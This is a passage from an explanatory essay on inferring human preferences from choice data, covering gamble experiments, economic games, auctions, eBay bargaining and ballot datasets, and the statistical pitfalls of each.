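Earlier researchers had usually proposed a particular curve for $u$ or $\pi$ and tested it on a few dozen problems. Peterson and colleagues instead used neural networks to learn the best-fitting curve of any shape. For expected utility, the network could transform the payoffs with any function but had to multiply the results by the true probabilities and add them up. For prospect theory, it could transform the probabilities too. They then removed constraints step by step, until the last network could use any function of the numbers describing both gambles to make a prediction. They trained each version on about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others.

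| Kind of theory | What the network could learn | Majority choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The worth of each payoff | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | The worth of each payoff and the weight of each probability | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | When to use each of two utility curves and two weighting curves | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained | Anything | 84.81% |

These figures are shares of problems, not of people. A prediction counts as correct if the model and the participants favour the same gamble, whether with 51% of choices or 99%.

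Prospect theory correctly predicts choices in only about 9 more problems per 1,000 than expected utility theory. Letting the value of one gamble depend on the other improves predictions more. Peterson and colleagues found that most of this effect came from the payoffs in the competing gamble. This is a problem for preference learning, because the softmax rule gives each option a value of its own, and no single number can represent how much people want a gamble if its appeal changes with the alternative. The mixture of theories model captures the effect by switching between familiar curves, and one of its two utility curves gives losses more weight than gains.

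With about 16 people per problem, even a perfect theory would mispredict some majority choices. Suppose 60% of people in general prefer gamble A, and each participant always chooses the same gamble. A group of 16 then has about a 14% chance of containing more people who prefer B, and about the same chance of a tie. So 84.81% may be closer to the best possible score than it looks. In *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, Srivastava and Sifar (2022) even find it surprising that models predict risky choices so closely, given how variable those choices are.

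Individuals' choices are harder to predict than those of groups. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted their mixture model to single participants, its mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and actual choice rates) was 0.058, against 0.063 for prospect theory. For whole groups, its error was a little over half that of prospect theory. Much of what the mixture model learned was therefore about group behavior, though one person's choices also contain more noise that no model could predict.

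To get explanations as well as predictions, Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model to write out its reasoning before predicting the choice rates in choices13k. They rewarded it only for the accuracy and format of its answers. Its error was 0.0148, between the 0.0204 that they quote for learned prospect theory and the 0.0113 for the mixture. When they replaced the human data with choices by a simulated maximizer of expected value, the written reasoning changed to match. The explanations therefore depend on the data, but they are guesses about why a group chose as it did, and the participants gave no reasons to compare them with.

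### Random answers look like weak preferences

Some choices13k participants seem not to have been trying. The best evidence comes from problems where one gamble is better whatever a person's taste for risk. For example, a coin flip between $30 and $20 is better than a coin flip between $25 and $20. In 95% of such problems in a similar laboratory experiment, between 84 and 100% of participants chose the better gamble. The corresponding range in choices13k was 62 to 97%.

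The difference is large enough that models fitted to the laboratory data predict choices13k poorly. A neural network fitted to the laboratory data is typically off by about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems, but by about 16 on choices13k. Noise accounts for a good part of this. The typical error on choices13k falls to about 12 points if we assume that 28% of participants answer at random and the rest choose less consistently than students in the laboratory. That closes more than half of the gap between this network and one trained on choices13k itself. The 28% is an estimate from a model, though. Nobody has identified these participants, and some of them may have been confused rather than careless.

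The effect on an inferred preference is easy to calculate. Suppose attentive people choose A 90% of the time, but 20% of participants answer at random. The recorded share is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82.$$

Under the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$, a choice probability of 90% corresponds to a value difference of $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$, and 82% to about 1.5. The researcher therefore underestimates the preference by nearly a third.

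Lowering $\beta$ for everyone doesn't fix this, because random answers shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. A true 60% becomes 58%, and a true 99% becomes 89%. The order of the preferences stays the same, but the second, which is really about 11 times as strong as the first, looks only 6.5 times as strong in the recorded data.

Bourgin and colleagues excluded people who chose the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time. This rule catches someone who keeps clicking the left button, but not someone who clicks at random, because random clicks fall on both sides about equally. A researcher could also look for people who keep choosing plainly worse gambles, but that requires individual records, which the public file lacks.

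Peterson and colleagues found that cumulative prospect theory did better than the original version with small amounts of data, but slightly worse with all of it. Some of that reversal could be noise from careless answers to easy problems, because only the original formula can assign a higher value to a plainly worse gamble than to a better one.

### A smaller and better record

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the data for CPC18, a prediction competition held in 2018. The dataset covers only 270 problems, more than half of them from an earlier competition, CPC15, but contains 694,500 decisions by 926 people. The participants were mostly students at two Israeli universities, and each made 25 choices in each of 30 problems. In the newer experiments, they earned about 40 shekels (11 dollars) on average for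 45 minutes, and the amount depended on one randomly selected choice. The raw records are public.

Competitors had to predict choice rates in 60 problems they had never seen. One of the organizers' baselines was a theory called BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. It predicts that a person takes A over B when

$$(BEV_A - BEV_B) + (ST_A - ST_B) + e > 0.$$

The first bracket is the difference between her best estimates of the two expected values. The second comes from imagining a few outcomes of each gamble, often in biased ways. She may assume the worst, treat all outcomes as equally likely, consider only whether she wins or loses, or try to avoid immediate regret. The last term, $e$, is random error.

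The winning entry fed BEAST's predictions, and separate measures of the tendencies behind them, into a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Plonsky and colleagues score each entry by how many people you would have to watch choose before their average predicted the next person better than the entry did. The winner scored about 24. An entry that used BEAST-like theory without machine learning came second, with nearly 23, and the only entry without behavioural theory came 16th, with 15. Fourteen entries were not significantly worse than the winner, so the exact order means little. The result still supports using theory when there are only a few hundred problems to learn from. On the much larger choices13k, BEAST predicted less accurately than Peterson and colleagues' best networks.

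BEAST also beat cumulative prospect theory on choices made before any feedback, with a score of about 15 against 7, although researchers designed prospect theory for such choices. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* uses CPC15 as evidence that open competitions help a field look beyond its usual assumptions. But BEAST had some advantage, since its designers developed it on the same kind of problems. Another large comparison tested 58 published models on individual people's choices. A variant of cumulative prospect theory came first for gambles with only gains and for gambles that mixed gains and losses.

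For learning preferences, the more important difference is how each theory explains a person's caution. Expected utility attributes it to the reward, because each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last. BEAST treats the reward as the money itself and attributes the caution to the planner, as pessimism or fear of regret. Suppose a woman turns down a gamble with a higher average payoff, and a machine now manages her savings. Under expected utility, the machine should turn down similar gambles for her. Under BEAST, it might accept them and spare her the worry of choosing. BEAST's better predictions don't show that she wants the machine to accept them, because fear of regret could be a bias or a good reason to avoid a gamble.

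The individual records in CPC18 also allow tests of whether people follow any single formula. In *How Many Mechanisms?*, Seror (2026) asked how far a few rules of thumb, such as "pick the option whose most likely payoff is higher", could account for each person's choices. He compared the result with choices simulated from standard theories fitted to the same person. Of 686 people, 61.5% relied on a few rules more than cumulative prospect theory could explain, and 52.9% more than BEAST could. The average excess was small, at 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 61.5% fell to 23% when the test allowed for the particular problems each person faced. So people may well switch between rules, but the evidence is fairly weak.

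### When the money is large

The television show *Deal or No Deal* is close to a gambling experiment with very large stakes. In the Dutch version, a contestant picks one of 26 closed briefcases, which contain prizes from one cent to five million euros. She opens the others in stages, and after each stage a banker offers to buy her briefcase. She can accept the offer or play on. Everyone can see which prizes are left, so the probabilities are known.

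In a 2008 study of 151 contestants from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, Thierry Post, Martijn van den Assem, Guido Baltussen and Richard Thaler found that people took more risks after very bad or very good luck. One Dutch contestant, Frank, had lost all the big prizes and had only two possible prizes left, 10 euros and 10,000 euros. The banker offered him 6,000 euros, well above the average of 5,005. He refused and went home with 10 euros. Expected utility can explain this only if Frank liked risk at that moment. Prospect theory offers a more natural explanation, that he still compared every outcome with the fortune he had hoped for, so 6,000 euros felt like a loss.

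Choices on Deal or No Deal involve large stakes, but the data has other weaknesses. Each contestant faces at most nine offers, too few for a good estimate of one person's attitude to risk. The banker's offers start low and rise towards the average of the remaining prizes, so they provide much less useful variation than randomly drawn gambles. The contestants applied to be on television, and producers picked them partly for being entertaining. Contestants also choose in front of an audience, which may admire a refusal more than a sensible deal.

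Betting records cover far more people than gambling experiments but reveal less about each choice. One public dataset covers eight months of betting by 40,499 customers who opened accounts with the bookmaker bwin in February 2005. It gives daily totals of bets, stakes and winnings, but not the odds of each bet or the bets that customers looked at but didn't place. Even with the odds, a researcher would not know how likely customers thought they were to win. Bookmakers set odds that make the average bet lose money, so someone who backs her football team may overestimate its chances, like long shots or enjoy the match more with money on it. These records are better suited to studying how gambling habits, including harmful ones, develop than to measuring how people value risk.

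### Does a taste for risk carry over?

A preference measured with gambles is more useful if it also holds elsewhere, but it doesn't always hold even within one experiment. The CPC problems reproduce a well-known reversal in which people tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read a description of a gamble, but too little after they see the results of repeated choices. Someone might pay for a 1% chance of a big prize, watch it fail 20 times and then refuse it, even though the odds were on the screen throughout. *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences* (Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in standard theory, feedback should make no difference when the odds are fully described. The paper notes that earlier experiments generally found that it did, with conflicting findings about how and why.

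The agreement is even weaker across different tasks. In a 2017 study, Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 people 39 measures of risk-taking. People who took risks in one laboratory task were only slightly more likely to take them in another. Their answers to questions about their own attitudes and habits agreed with one another much better and were more stable over six months.

Some of the disagreement between tasks must be noise. If two tasks measured exactly the same attitude, but half of the variation in each set of scores was random, the scores would correlate at only 0.5. Better measurement would raise the correlation, though probably not enough to justify setting the risk level of someone's pension from her choices between small gambles. It is also sensible to ask her about risk, even though she has nothing at stake when she answers.

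## What do auctions, bargaining and games between people show?

When a person's payoff depends on someone else, her choice reflects her guess about what the other person will do as well as what she wants. Someone choosing between two gambles doesn't have to guess the odds, because they are shown on the screen.

Suppose Alice and her colleague Ben each pick an option without seeing the other's choice, and earn these amounts in cents:

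| | Ben picks C | Ben picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Alice picks A | 25 for her, 30 for him | 30 for her, 10 for him |
| Alice picks B | 35 for her, 5 for him | 15 for her, 2 for him |

C pays Ben more than D whatever Alice does. If she notices this, she can expect him to pick C, and she can earn 35 cents by picking B. If she picks A instead, perhaps she never looked at Ben's payoffs and thought he was equally likely to pick C or D, in which case A pays her more on average (27.5 cents against 25). Perhaps she expected C and gave up 10 cents so that Ben would get 30 instead of 5. Or perhaps she was fairly sure he would pick C but didn't want to risk ending up with 15.

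Watching her play again and again would not settle the matter. Let $q$ be the probability she gives to Ben picking C. If she cares only about her average earnings, A is worth $15 - 25q$ cents more to her than B, and the softmax rule gives

$$\beta\,(15 - 25q) = \ln \frac{P(A)}{1 - P(A)}.$$

If she picks A 73% of the time, the right-hand side is about 1. She could believe that $q = 0.2$ and have a consistency $\beta$ of 0.1, or believe that $q = 0.5$ and have a $\beta$ of 0.4. We can't tell which from this percentage alone, because the difference in value between her options depends on her belief, which nobody recorded. Chess data avoid this problem because an engine supplies the difference in value between two moves.

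The obvious way to learn what people expect their opponents to do is to ask them. *Identifying level-$k$ reasoning in repeated games* (2026) asked people how likely their opponents were to use each of ten strategies, then compared each person's own strategy with the best reply to those beliefs. The largest group, 56 people, gave every strategy the same 10%. They may have had no idea, or they may have wanted to get past the question quickly. Researchers who study sharing avoid the problem by using games in which nobody needs to guess what others will do, while those who study auctions usually assume that people guess correctly.

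### Ninety thousand choices in simple games

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports 93,460 choices by 4,673 Americans in games like Alice and Ben's. The dataset covers 1,208 games, each seen from both sides, for a total of 2,416 decision problems with about 39 choices each. Each person played 20 games, each against a new opponent, and learned the results only at the end. One randomly selected game paid a bonus of up to 50 cents. Anyone can download the data.

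The classical prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player could gain by switching alone. In the example, it is B for Alice and C for Ben. Zhu and colleagues scored each theory by how much it improved on random guessing, as a percentage of an unrestricted neural network's improvement. Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A theory in which players dislike risk, follow the softmax rule with the same consistency in every game, and assume that their opponents choose at random scored 82%.

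The unrestricted network predicted best but did not explain how people choose. So Zhu and colleagues kept the formulas of the behavioural theory and let neural networks adjust only some of the numbers in them. In one version, players always reason two steps ahead ("he will assume I choose at random, so he will pick C, so I should pick B"). From the payoffs, the networks set two numbers for each game: how consistently players choose the option with the highest expected payoff, and how consistent they expect their opponents to be. This version scored 96%. Letting the number of reasoning steps vary as well raised the score only to 97%.

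Most of the improvement came from players' own consistency, which varied between games. Zhu and colleagues then combined features of the payoffs that went with low consistency into an index of complexity. These included the number of reasoning steps a game requires, how hard it is to weigh the options, the spread of the payoffs, and how unequal they are between the players. In a second experiment, with 500 new games and 1,008 people, players took longer and felt less certain in games that scored higher on the index. The correlations were 0.23 and 0.24, so the index accounts for only about 5 or 6% of the variation in each measure.

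A researcher who assumes that people are equally consistent in every game will take the mistakes they make in harder games as evidence that they care less about the payoff. Suppose the better option has a 10-cent advantage in both a simple game and a harder one. In the simple game, people's consistency is $\beta = 0.2$ and they take the better option 88% of the time. In the harder game, $\beta$ falls to 0.05 and they take it 62% of the time. If the researcher still uses 0.2 for the harder game, she will infer an advantage of 2.5 cents instead of 10.

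The index may also count kindness as difficulty. The theories that Zhu and colleagues fitted assume that players care only about their own earnings. If Alice gives up 10 cents so that Ben gets 25 cents more, her choice counts as an error under these theories, and such choices are most likely in games with unequal payoffs. Inequality may therefore be in the index partly because some people dislike it. The longer response times don't rule this out, since deciding whether to be kind also takes time.

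### Generosity or fear of rejection?

In the ultimatum game, where rejecting the proposed split leaves both players with nothing, the average offer is around 40%, and most people reject offers of 20% or less. A high offer may look generous, but suppose a proposer with 100 dollars cares only about money and believes the following:

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Average amount she keeps |
|---|---|---|
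| 20 | 40% | 32 |
| 30 | 70% | 49 |
| 40 | 90% | 54 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 |

In the ultimatum game, a selfish proposer will offer 40 if she believes the other player would refuse anything less. In the dictator game the other player can't refuse, so a selfish proposer gives nothing, regardless of what she believes. The difference between offers in the two games is therefore an estimate of how much of an ultimatum offer comes from fear of rejection.

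One large pooled dataset of these games comes from MobLab, a company whose software teachers use to run economic experiments in class. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, analysed 119,147 of its decisions, made by 78,657 people in more than 35 countries. On average, 10,335 dictators gave away 25.7 out of 100, and 5,291 ultimatum proposers offered 44.1. Taken at face value, the difference means that proposers offered about 18 points more to avoid being refused. But most of the players were students, and many played for no real money, so they could be generous without losing any.

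*Social preferences across different populations* pooled published experiments with stricter rules, such as real stakes of at least four dollars and full anonymity. It has 144 average offers from dictator games in 30 countries and 96 from ultimatum games in 29. The gap between offers in the two games was less clear in less developed countries, which could mean that fear of rejection matters less there or that the data is thinner, because most experiments have used Western participants.

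The paper treats the average ultimatum offer as a measure of what a society considers fair, on the grounds that a selfish proposer who judges others correctly will offer the average of the minimum amounts people accept. But a selfish proposer wouldn't necessarily offer the average if those minimums vary. In the MobLab data, the average minimum was 34.9, but at least half of the responders would accept no less than 40, so an offer of 35 would fail at least half the time. A selfish proposer who knew this might well offer more.

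Dictator gifts also depend on more than generosity. The same paper excluded experiments where someone might observe the gift or where the instructions called the other player a "partner", because both can make people give more. It also excluded those where the dictator had earned her position, because she may then feel entitled to keep more. We can't infer from a gift of 25 dollars in one of these experiments what the same person would give a stranger in the street.

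The responder in an ultimatum game has an easier decision to interpret. In a single anonymous game she has no reason to guess what the proposer expects, because her best policy is to accept whatever she prefers to nothing. If she turns down 20 dollars, she has paid 20 dollars to stop someone else getting 80. A well-known model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt represents this by subtracting $\alpha$ times the amount by which the other player is ahead. Accepting an offer $s$ below 50 is then worth $s - \alpha(100 - 2s)$, and rejecting it is worth 0, so she accepts if

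$$s \ge \frac{100\,\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}.$$

Someone with $\alpha = 0.5$ accepts 25 or more, and someone with $\alpha = 1$ accepts 33.3 or more. The average MobLab minimum corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 1.2. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* finds no consensus on which values are plausible, despite some 20 years of experiments. The formula also can't distinguish a dislike of inequality from a wish to punish a greedy proposer.

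There is some evidence that people's choices carry over from one of these games to another. Jackson and colleagues asked a language model to play each game as a person with given levels of traits such as trust and risk aversion. They found the levels that best matched a player's choices in all games but one, then used them to predict the player's choices in the remaining game. The error was 11% larger than that of a machine-learning model trained on other people's play of that game. Using a random person's choice as the prediction gave an error 43% larger than the model's. The 11% somewhat understates the method's error, because it uses whichever set of traits worked best for each game. The traits also may not be ones the players really have. In a separate test of how well the method could match players' choices, even irrelevant traits, such as the amount of milk in a person's coffee, gave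 a better match than no traits.

Only 1,734 of the 78,657 people in MobLab's records played five or more roles, so the records are much more useful for learning about the population than about any one player.

### Working back from a bid to a value

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. A person who bids the item's full value to her gains nothing by winning, so sensible bidders bid less. The amount they subtract depends on what they expect their rivals to bid.

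*Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions* (Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong, 2000) showed how to recover bidders' values from their bids without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution of values. The key assumption is that bidders know how their rivals' bids are distributed. This lets the researcher use the distribution of recorded bids in place of the bidders' beliefs.

Let $n$ be the number of bidders, $G(b)$ the share of bids below $b$, and $g(b)$ the density of bids around $b$. Someone with value $v$ who bids $b$ beats all her rivals with probability $G(b)^{n-1}$ and gains $v - b$ if she does. Her average gain is $(v - b)\,G(b)^{n-1}$. At the best bid, the extra chance of winning from bidding slightly more exactly offsets the lost profit, which gives the formula in the online textbook chapter *Structural Models of Auctions*:

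$$v = b + \frac{1}{n-1}\,\frac{G(b)}{g(b)}.$$

Every term on the right side of the formula can come from the records. The formula also assumes that each bidder knows her own value and that this value is unrelated to what the other bidders know. It would fail for an auction of an oil field, where a rival's low bid may be a sign that there is less oil.

If two bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both care only about their average gain, each does best by bidding half her value. The bids are then spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so $G(b) = 2b$, $g(b) = 2$, and the formula gives $v = b + 2b/2 = 2b$. A bidder who values the item at 0.6 bids 0.3, and the method correctly recovers 0.6 from that bid.

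Now suppose that both bidders dislike risk, and that their utility is the square root of their gain. They bid higher to reduce the chance of losing. The best bid maximizes $\sqrt{v-b}\;G(b)$, and is two thirds of the bidder's value. Bids are now spread evenly from 0 to 2/3, so $G(b) = 1.5b$ and $g(b) = 1.5$, and the formula again gives $v = 2b$. The method therefore overstates every value by a third. For example, someone with a value of 0.6 bids 0.4, and the method infers a value of 0.8.

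The researcher could not detect the mistake from the bids, because bidders with no dislike of risk and values between 0 and 4/3 would produce exactly the same ones. She would also see the same bids if both bidders cared only about their average gain but wrongly thought they each faced two rivals, because the best bid against two such rivals is also two thirds of the value. So the same records fit a high value, a dislike of risk or a mistaken belief, and more auctions of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

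Auctions with different numbers of bidders would help.

| | Two bidders | Three bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Bid by someone who cares only about her average gain | 1/2 of value | 2/3 of value |
| Value the method infers for her | Correct | Correct |
| Bid by someone with square-root utility | 2/3 of value | 4/5 of value |
| Value the method infers for her | 33% too high | 20% too high |

If the items are alike, people's values shouldn't fall when a third bidder joins, so a fall of a tenth in the inferred values is evidence that the bidders dislike risk. This works only if the number of bidders is unrelated to the quality of the item, but better items tend to attract more bidders. Campo, Guerre and colleagues instead assume a general form for the utility function and estimate it together with the values, using US Forest Service timber sales (*Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions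 with Risk Averse Bidders*). Bidders can also invalidate the inference by agreeing to keep prices low, so the textbook chapter *Estimating Auction Models* tests for collusion among loggers.

### Why a losing bid gives only a bound

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. Suppose a woman bids 20 dollars for a lamp, a rival jumps to 35, and she drops out. The lamp is worth at least 20 dollars to her if she never bids more than its value to her, and at most about 35 if she always outbids a rival when she is willing to pay more. Her value can't be narrowed further from these bids. Even the upper limit is doubtful in online auctions, because she may have been asleep when the auction ended or have found another lamp.

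Many auction records contain only the final price, which is close to the second-highest value among the bidders. *Large sample properties for estimators based on the order statistics approach* (Menzel and Morganti, 2013) shows that working back from such prices to everyone's values can be very imprecise. One reason is that people with low values almost never set the price. With five bidders, the second-highest value falls in the bottom tenth of the population's values in only about one auction in 2,200.

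### Haggling on eBay

Max Daniel suggested eBay bidding, and there is a good public dataset from eBay, though it covers haggling rather than auctions. Under eBay's Best Offer system, a seller posts a price and a buyer can offer less. Each side could make up to three offers until 2017, when eBay raised the limit to five. The *eBay Best Offer Bargaining Data*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), covers 98 million listings from May 2012 to June 2013. One file gives each listing's category, asking price and, for some products, a reference price from comparable sales. The other gives every offer and counteroffer, along with its timing, its outcome and both parties' past activity. eBay has removed personal details and cleared the data for research.

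*Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) analysed 88.4 million of these listings. About a fifth received an offer, which led to 25.5 million negotiations between 4.7 million buyers and 1.2 million sellers. The average first offer was 61% of the asking price, and 45% of negotiations ended in a deal.

These records put bounds on values much as ascending auctions do. A buyer who offers 60 dollars presumably wants the item at that price. A seller who declines the offer is harder to interpret, since she may value the item at less than 60 dollars and expect the buyer to make another offer. That would be a reasonable gamble, because 37% of the buyers whose first offer was declined made another.

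Backus and colleagues also found that about 7% of offers lay exactly halfway between the two sides' latest positions, and that people accepted these offers unusually often. Making a first offer at the halfway point raised its chance of acceptance by about 5 percentage points, roughly as much as offering an extra 6% of the asking price. Sellers were therefore more likely to accept 50 dollars on a 100-dollar item than 52. Backus and colleagues suggest that people care about fairness. But a seller who wants only money might also accept 50 and refuse 52, if he believes that a buyer who splits the difference has made her final offer while one who offers 52 might go to 60. This explanation can't be ruled out from the offers alone.

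### Poker

Poker records are better for studying how people reason about hidden information than for measuring how much they want money or like risk. The stakes are real money, the rules allow only a few actions at each turn, and online sites can record every action. But players usually see only their own cards, and a losing hand often stays hidden for good. If a player raises and everyone else folds, the record looks the same whether she had two aces or was bluffing. The hands that players do reveal are a biased sample, because they come from rounds that didn't end with everyone else folding. Even with all the cards, a researcher would have to work out what each player thought the others held. Players also choose to play even though they lose money as a group, because the site takes a share of the stakes. Someone who loses for years may enjoy the game, overrate her skill or be unable to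 stop.

### When do money amounts measure what people want?

Bids are in dollars, but they don't provide the common scale that choice rates lack, because a dollar can matter more to one person than to another. Suppose Alice bids 50 dollars for a lamp and Ben bids 80, and each has bid what the lamp is worth to them. If Ben earns four times as much as Alice, an extra dollar may matter only a quarter as much to him (the ratio if the utility of income is logarithmic, a common assumption). His 80 dollars are then the same sacrifice as 20 of hers, so she wants the lamp two and a half times as much as he does, but the auction gives it to him. A machine that added up people's bids to decide what a town should build would favour the rich in the same way.

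Money works much better for comparing one person's options. If Alice would pay 50 dollars for the lamp and 30 for a chair, she wants the lamp more, provided she is buying for herself and her finances haven't changed in between. One buyer in the eBay data took part in 5,697 negotiations in about a year. Such a buyer is probably a trader, whose offers reflect what she expects other people to pay and hardly reflect her own taste.

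Researchers can also mistake differences in wealth for differences in other preferences, such as patience. Backus and colleagues counted eBay buyers as patient if they chose the slowest delivery when faster options cost more. These buyers paid less for used goods, by about 7% of the usual price. That fits the theory that patient people bargain better, but someone short of money also has reason to choose cheap delivery and haggle hard. The dataset doesn't include buyers' incomes, so a researcher can't separate patience from lack of money.

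Experimenters can keep wealth from affecting bids by giving everyone the same number of tokens that buy nothing outside the experiment. The bids then show how much each person values one item relative to the others on offer. They still don't show whether one person wants an item more than another person does, because someone who badly wants everything and someone who hardly cares about any of it may divide their tokens in the same way.

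## What do votes and answers to moral dilemmas show?

Elections often cover questions that games and auctions leave out, such as who should govern or whether a town needs a new playground. They also give every voter one ballot regardless of income, while auctions give more say to people with more money. How much a ballot reveals about a voter depends on what she can write on it.

### One electorate, several ballots

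Suppose 100 people vote on three candidates, and these are their preferences:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | A or C | A or C |

If each voter can name only one candidate, A gets 40 votes, C gets 35, and B gets 25. But B would win a two-way race against A by 60 to 40, because C's supporters prefer B to A, and one against C by 65 to 35, because A's supporters prefer B to C. The single-choice count can't show this, because it would be the same if the supporters of A and C all ranked B last, in which case B would lose both two-way races by 75 to 25.

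Ranked ballots distinguish the two cases. To infer values from a ranking, a researcher can treat it as a series of softmax choices, in which the voter picks her favourite of the three candidates and then her favourite of the other two. With the consistency parameter set to 1,

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)} + e^{r(C)}} \times \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(B)} + e^{r(C)}}.$$

If A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a voter, she puts A first with probability about 0.67 and then B ahead of C with probability about 0.73, so she writes this ranking 49% of the time. A single-choice ballot gives the researcher only the first of these choices. The researcher also shouldn't fit one set of values to all 100 voters, because averaging would hide that A's supporters and C's supporters want opposite things.

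A ranking doesn't show how strongly people feel. Suppose the voters rate each candidate from 0 to 10. Everyone gives their favourite 10 and their last choice 0, and B's supporters give 0 to both of the others. If the supporters of A and C give B a 9, B's total is 925, against 400 for A and 350 for C. If they give B a 1, B's total is 325, the lowest of the three. The rankings are the same in both cases. Ratings share a problem with the auctions, though, because one voter's 9 may express no stronger a preference than another's 6.

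On an approval ballot, people mark every candidate they find acceptable. A ballot with only A marked could come from someone who detests B, or from someone who quite likes B but approves only candidates they like even more. A small dataset in PrefLib, an online library of preference data, helps distinguish these cases. Before the French presidential election of 2002, 398 students in Paris approved candidates and rated them on a 20-point scale, so a researcher can see how highly each student had to rate a candidate to approve of them.

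Even a complete set of ratings simplifies what people think. Mattei and Walsh, who founded PrefLib in 2013, doubt that anyone's real preferences form a neat ranking and treat rankings as approximations.

### Where to find real ballots

PrefLib's catalogue lists more than 14,000 files. They include all the valid ballots from three state elections in New South Wales, where voters can rank the candidates, and 12 elections of the American Psychological Association with 13,318 to 20,239 voters each. But in more than half of the files, each "voter" is something other than a person, such as a lap of a Formula 1 race, a day of a Spotify chart or a British constituency. Researchers have turned these into rankings to test voting rules. Other files record people's beliefs rather than their preferences. For example, 392 visitors to a fair in Greece ranked cities by cost of living. Since the true order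 is known, those rankings are useful for studying human error.

PrefLib's breakfast dataset is one of its smallest and one of its best for studying preferences. Green and Rao (1972) asked 21 business students and their wives to rank 15 breakfast items, such as toast, muffins and donuts. Each person gave an overall ranking and five more for particular occasions, such as a breakfast with bacon and eggs or a snack. The file links each person's six rankings, so a researcher can check whether people who put donuts near the top for a snack put them near the bottom for breakfast.

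Pabulib collects votes from participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. By mid-2026 it had 1,987 files covering 30 cities, 37,522 projects and 8,483,967 vote records. Pabulib's *The .pb File Format* allows four kinds of ballot: approvals, rankings, points that voters divide among projects, and scores. In Warsaw's citywide vote for 2023, 78,904 people voted on 138 projects. Each could approve up to ten, and they approved 8.2 on average. The records need careful reading, since Pabulib notes that in some years Warsaw's voters include people aged zero, probably because parents voted for their children.

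Some districts of Amsterdam use a "knapsack" ballot, which lets voters pick projects until their total cost reaches the budget. This shows more about trade-offs than an approval ballot does. Suppose the budget is 100,000 euros, a playground costs 60,000, longer library hours cost 40,000, and trees and benches cost 30,000 each. A voter who picks the playground and the library could have swapped the playground for both the trees and the benches. If the value of one project doesn't depend on the others, she wants the playground more than the trees and benches together. An approval ballot that let her choose three projects could show only that she wanted the playground more than any project she left out.

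The ballot format also changes what people pick. *Participatory Budgeting Preferences Data Set* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) contains votes from a Stanford platform where some residents answered the same budget question in two formats. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (2024) describes the data, which come from more than 150 real budgeting processes. In most of the votes it compared, people chose more expensive projects on approval ballots than on knapsack ballots. An apparent preference for expensive projects in approval votes may therefore be partly an effect of the format.

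The largest collection, *Cast vote records* (Kuriwaki, Reece and colleagues, 2024), covers the US election of November 2020. A cast vote record is a voting machine's electronic record of the choices on one ballot. Members of the public had obtained the files through records requests to investigate whether the presidential result was valid. The researchers standardized the files, compared the totals with official results, and kept only counties where no candidate's total was off by more than 1%. The collection contains the votes of 42.7 million people in 362 counties across 20 states, for up to six offices, from president to state legislator.

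| Source | Ballot type | Can a researcher follow a voter over time? | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefLib | Rankings, approvals and ratings | Rarely; a few small experiments link a person's answers | Vary by dataset |
| Pabulib | Mostly approvals in the largest votes; also rankings, points and scores | IDs number the voters within one vote | Free download; the legal notice covers privacy and names no licence |
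| Gelauff and Goel | Approvals, rankings and knapsack | Some voters answered in two formats in the same process | No attempts to identify voters; other restrictions may apply |
| Kuriwaki and colleagues | Nearly all single-choice | No, but the choices on one ballot are linked | Free download from the Dataverse repository |

### What a vote leaves out

In the example with 100 voters, C's supporters have a reason to vote strategically. If 16 of them vote for B instead of C, B beats A by 41 votes to 40, and all of C's supporters prefer that to a win for A. A researcher who took the ballots at face value would conclude that B was the favourite of 41 people, when the true number is 25.

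Suppose one of C's supporters values A at 0, B at 7 and C at 10. Her vote matters only if it makes or breaks a tie. If we ignore ties between B and C, she does better by voting for B whenever

$$7 \times P(\text{A and B tie}) > 10 \times P(\text{A and C tie}).$$

As in Alice's game with Ben, the researcher can't tell a sincere vote for B from a strategic one without knowing what the voter expected other people to do.

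Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe estimated in 2013 how common this is, using results from a Japanese general election. They found that between 63 and 85% of voters were strategic, meaning they took account of who could win, but only 1.4 to 4.2% of those strategic voters voted for someone other than their favourite. The figures differ so much because a voter whose favourite is a front-runner votes the same way whether or not she is strategic. These are estimates from a model of one country's elections, since ballots don't record motives. They suggest that most votes are sincere, but the few that are not probably come mainly from supporters of small parties. If 9% of voters favour a small party and a third of them vote for someone else, the party's support looks like 6%, even though only 3% of all voters were insincere.

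A single ballot also hardly ever changes the result. The Warsaw vote decided how to spend about 30 million zloty, but there were 78,904 voters, so the stakes for any one of them were closer to those in the online gambling experiments. A voter may therefore have little reason to read about all 138 projects, and may tick the ones with appealing names or the one her neighbour proposed.

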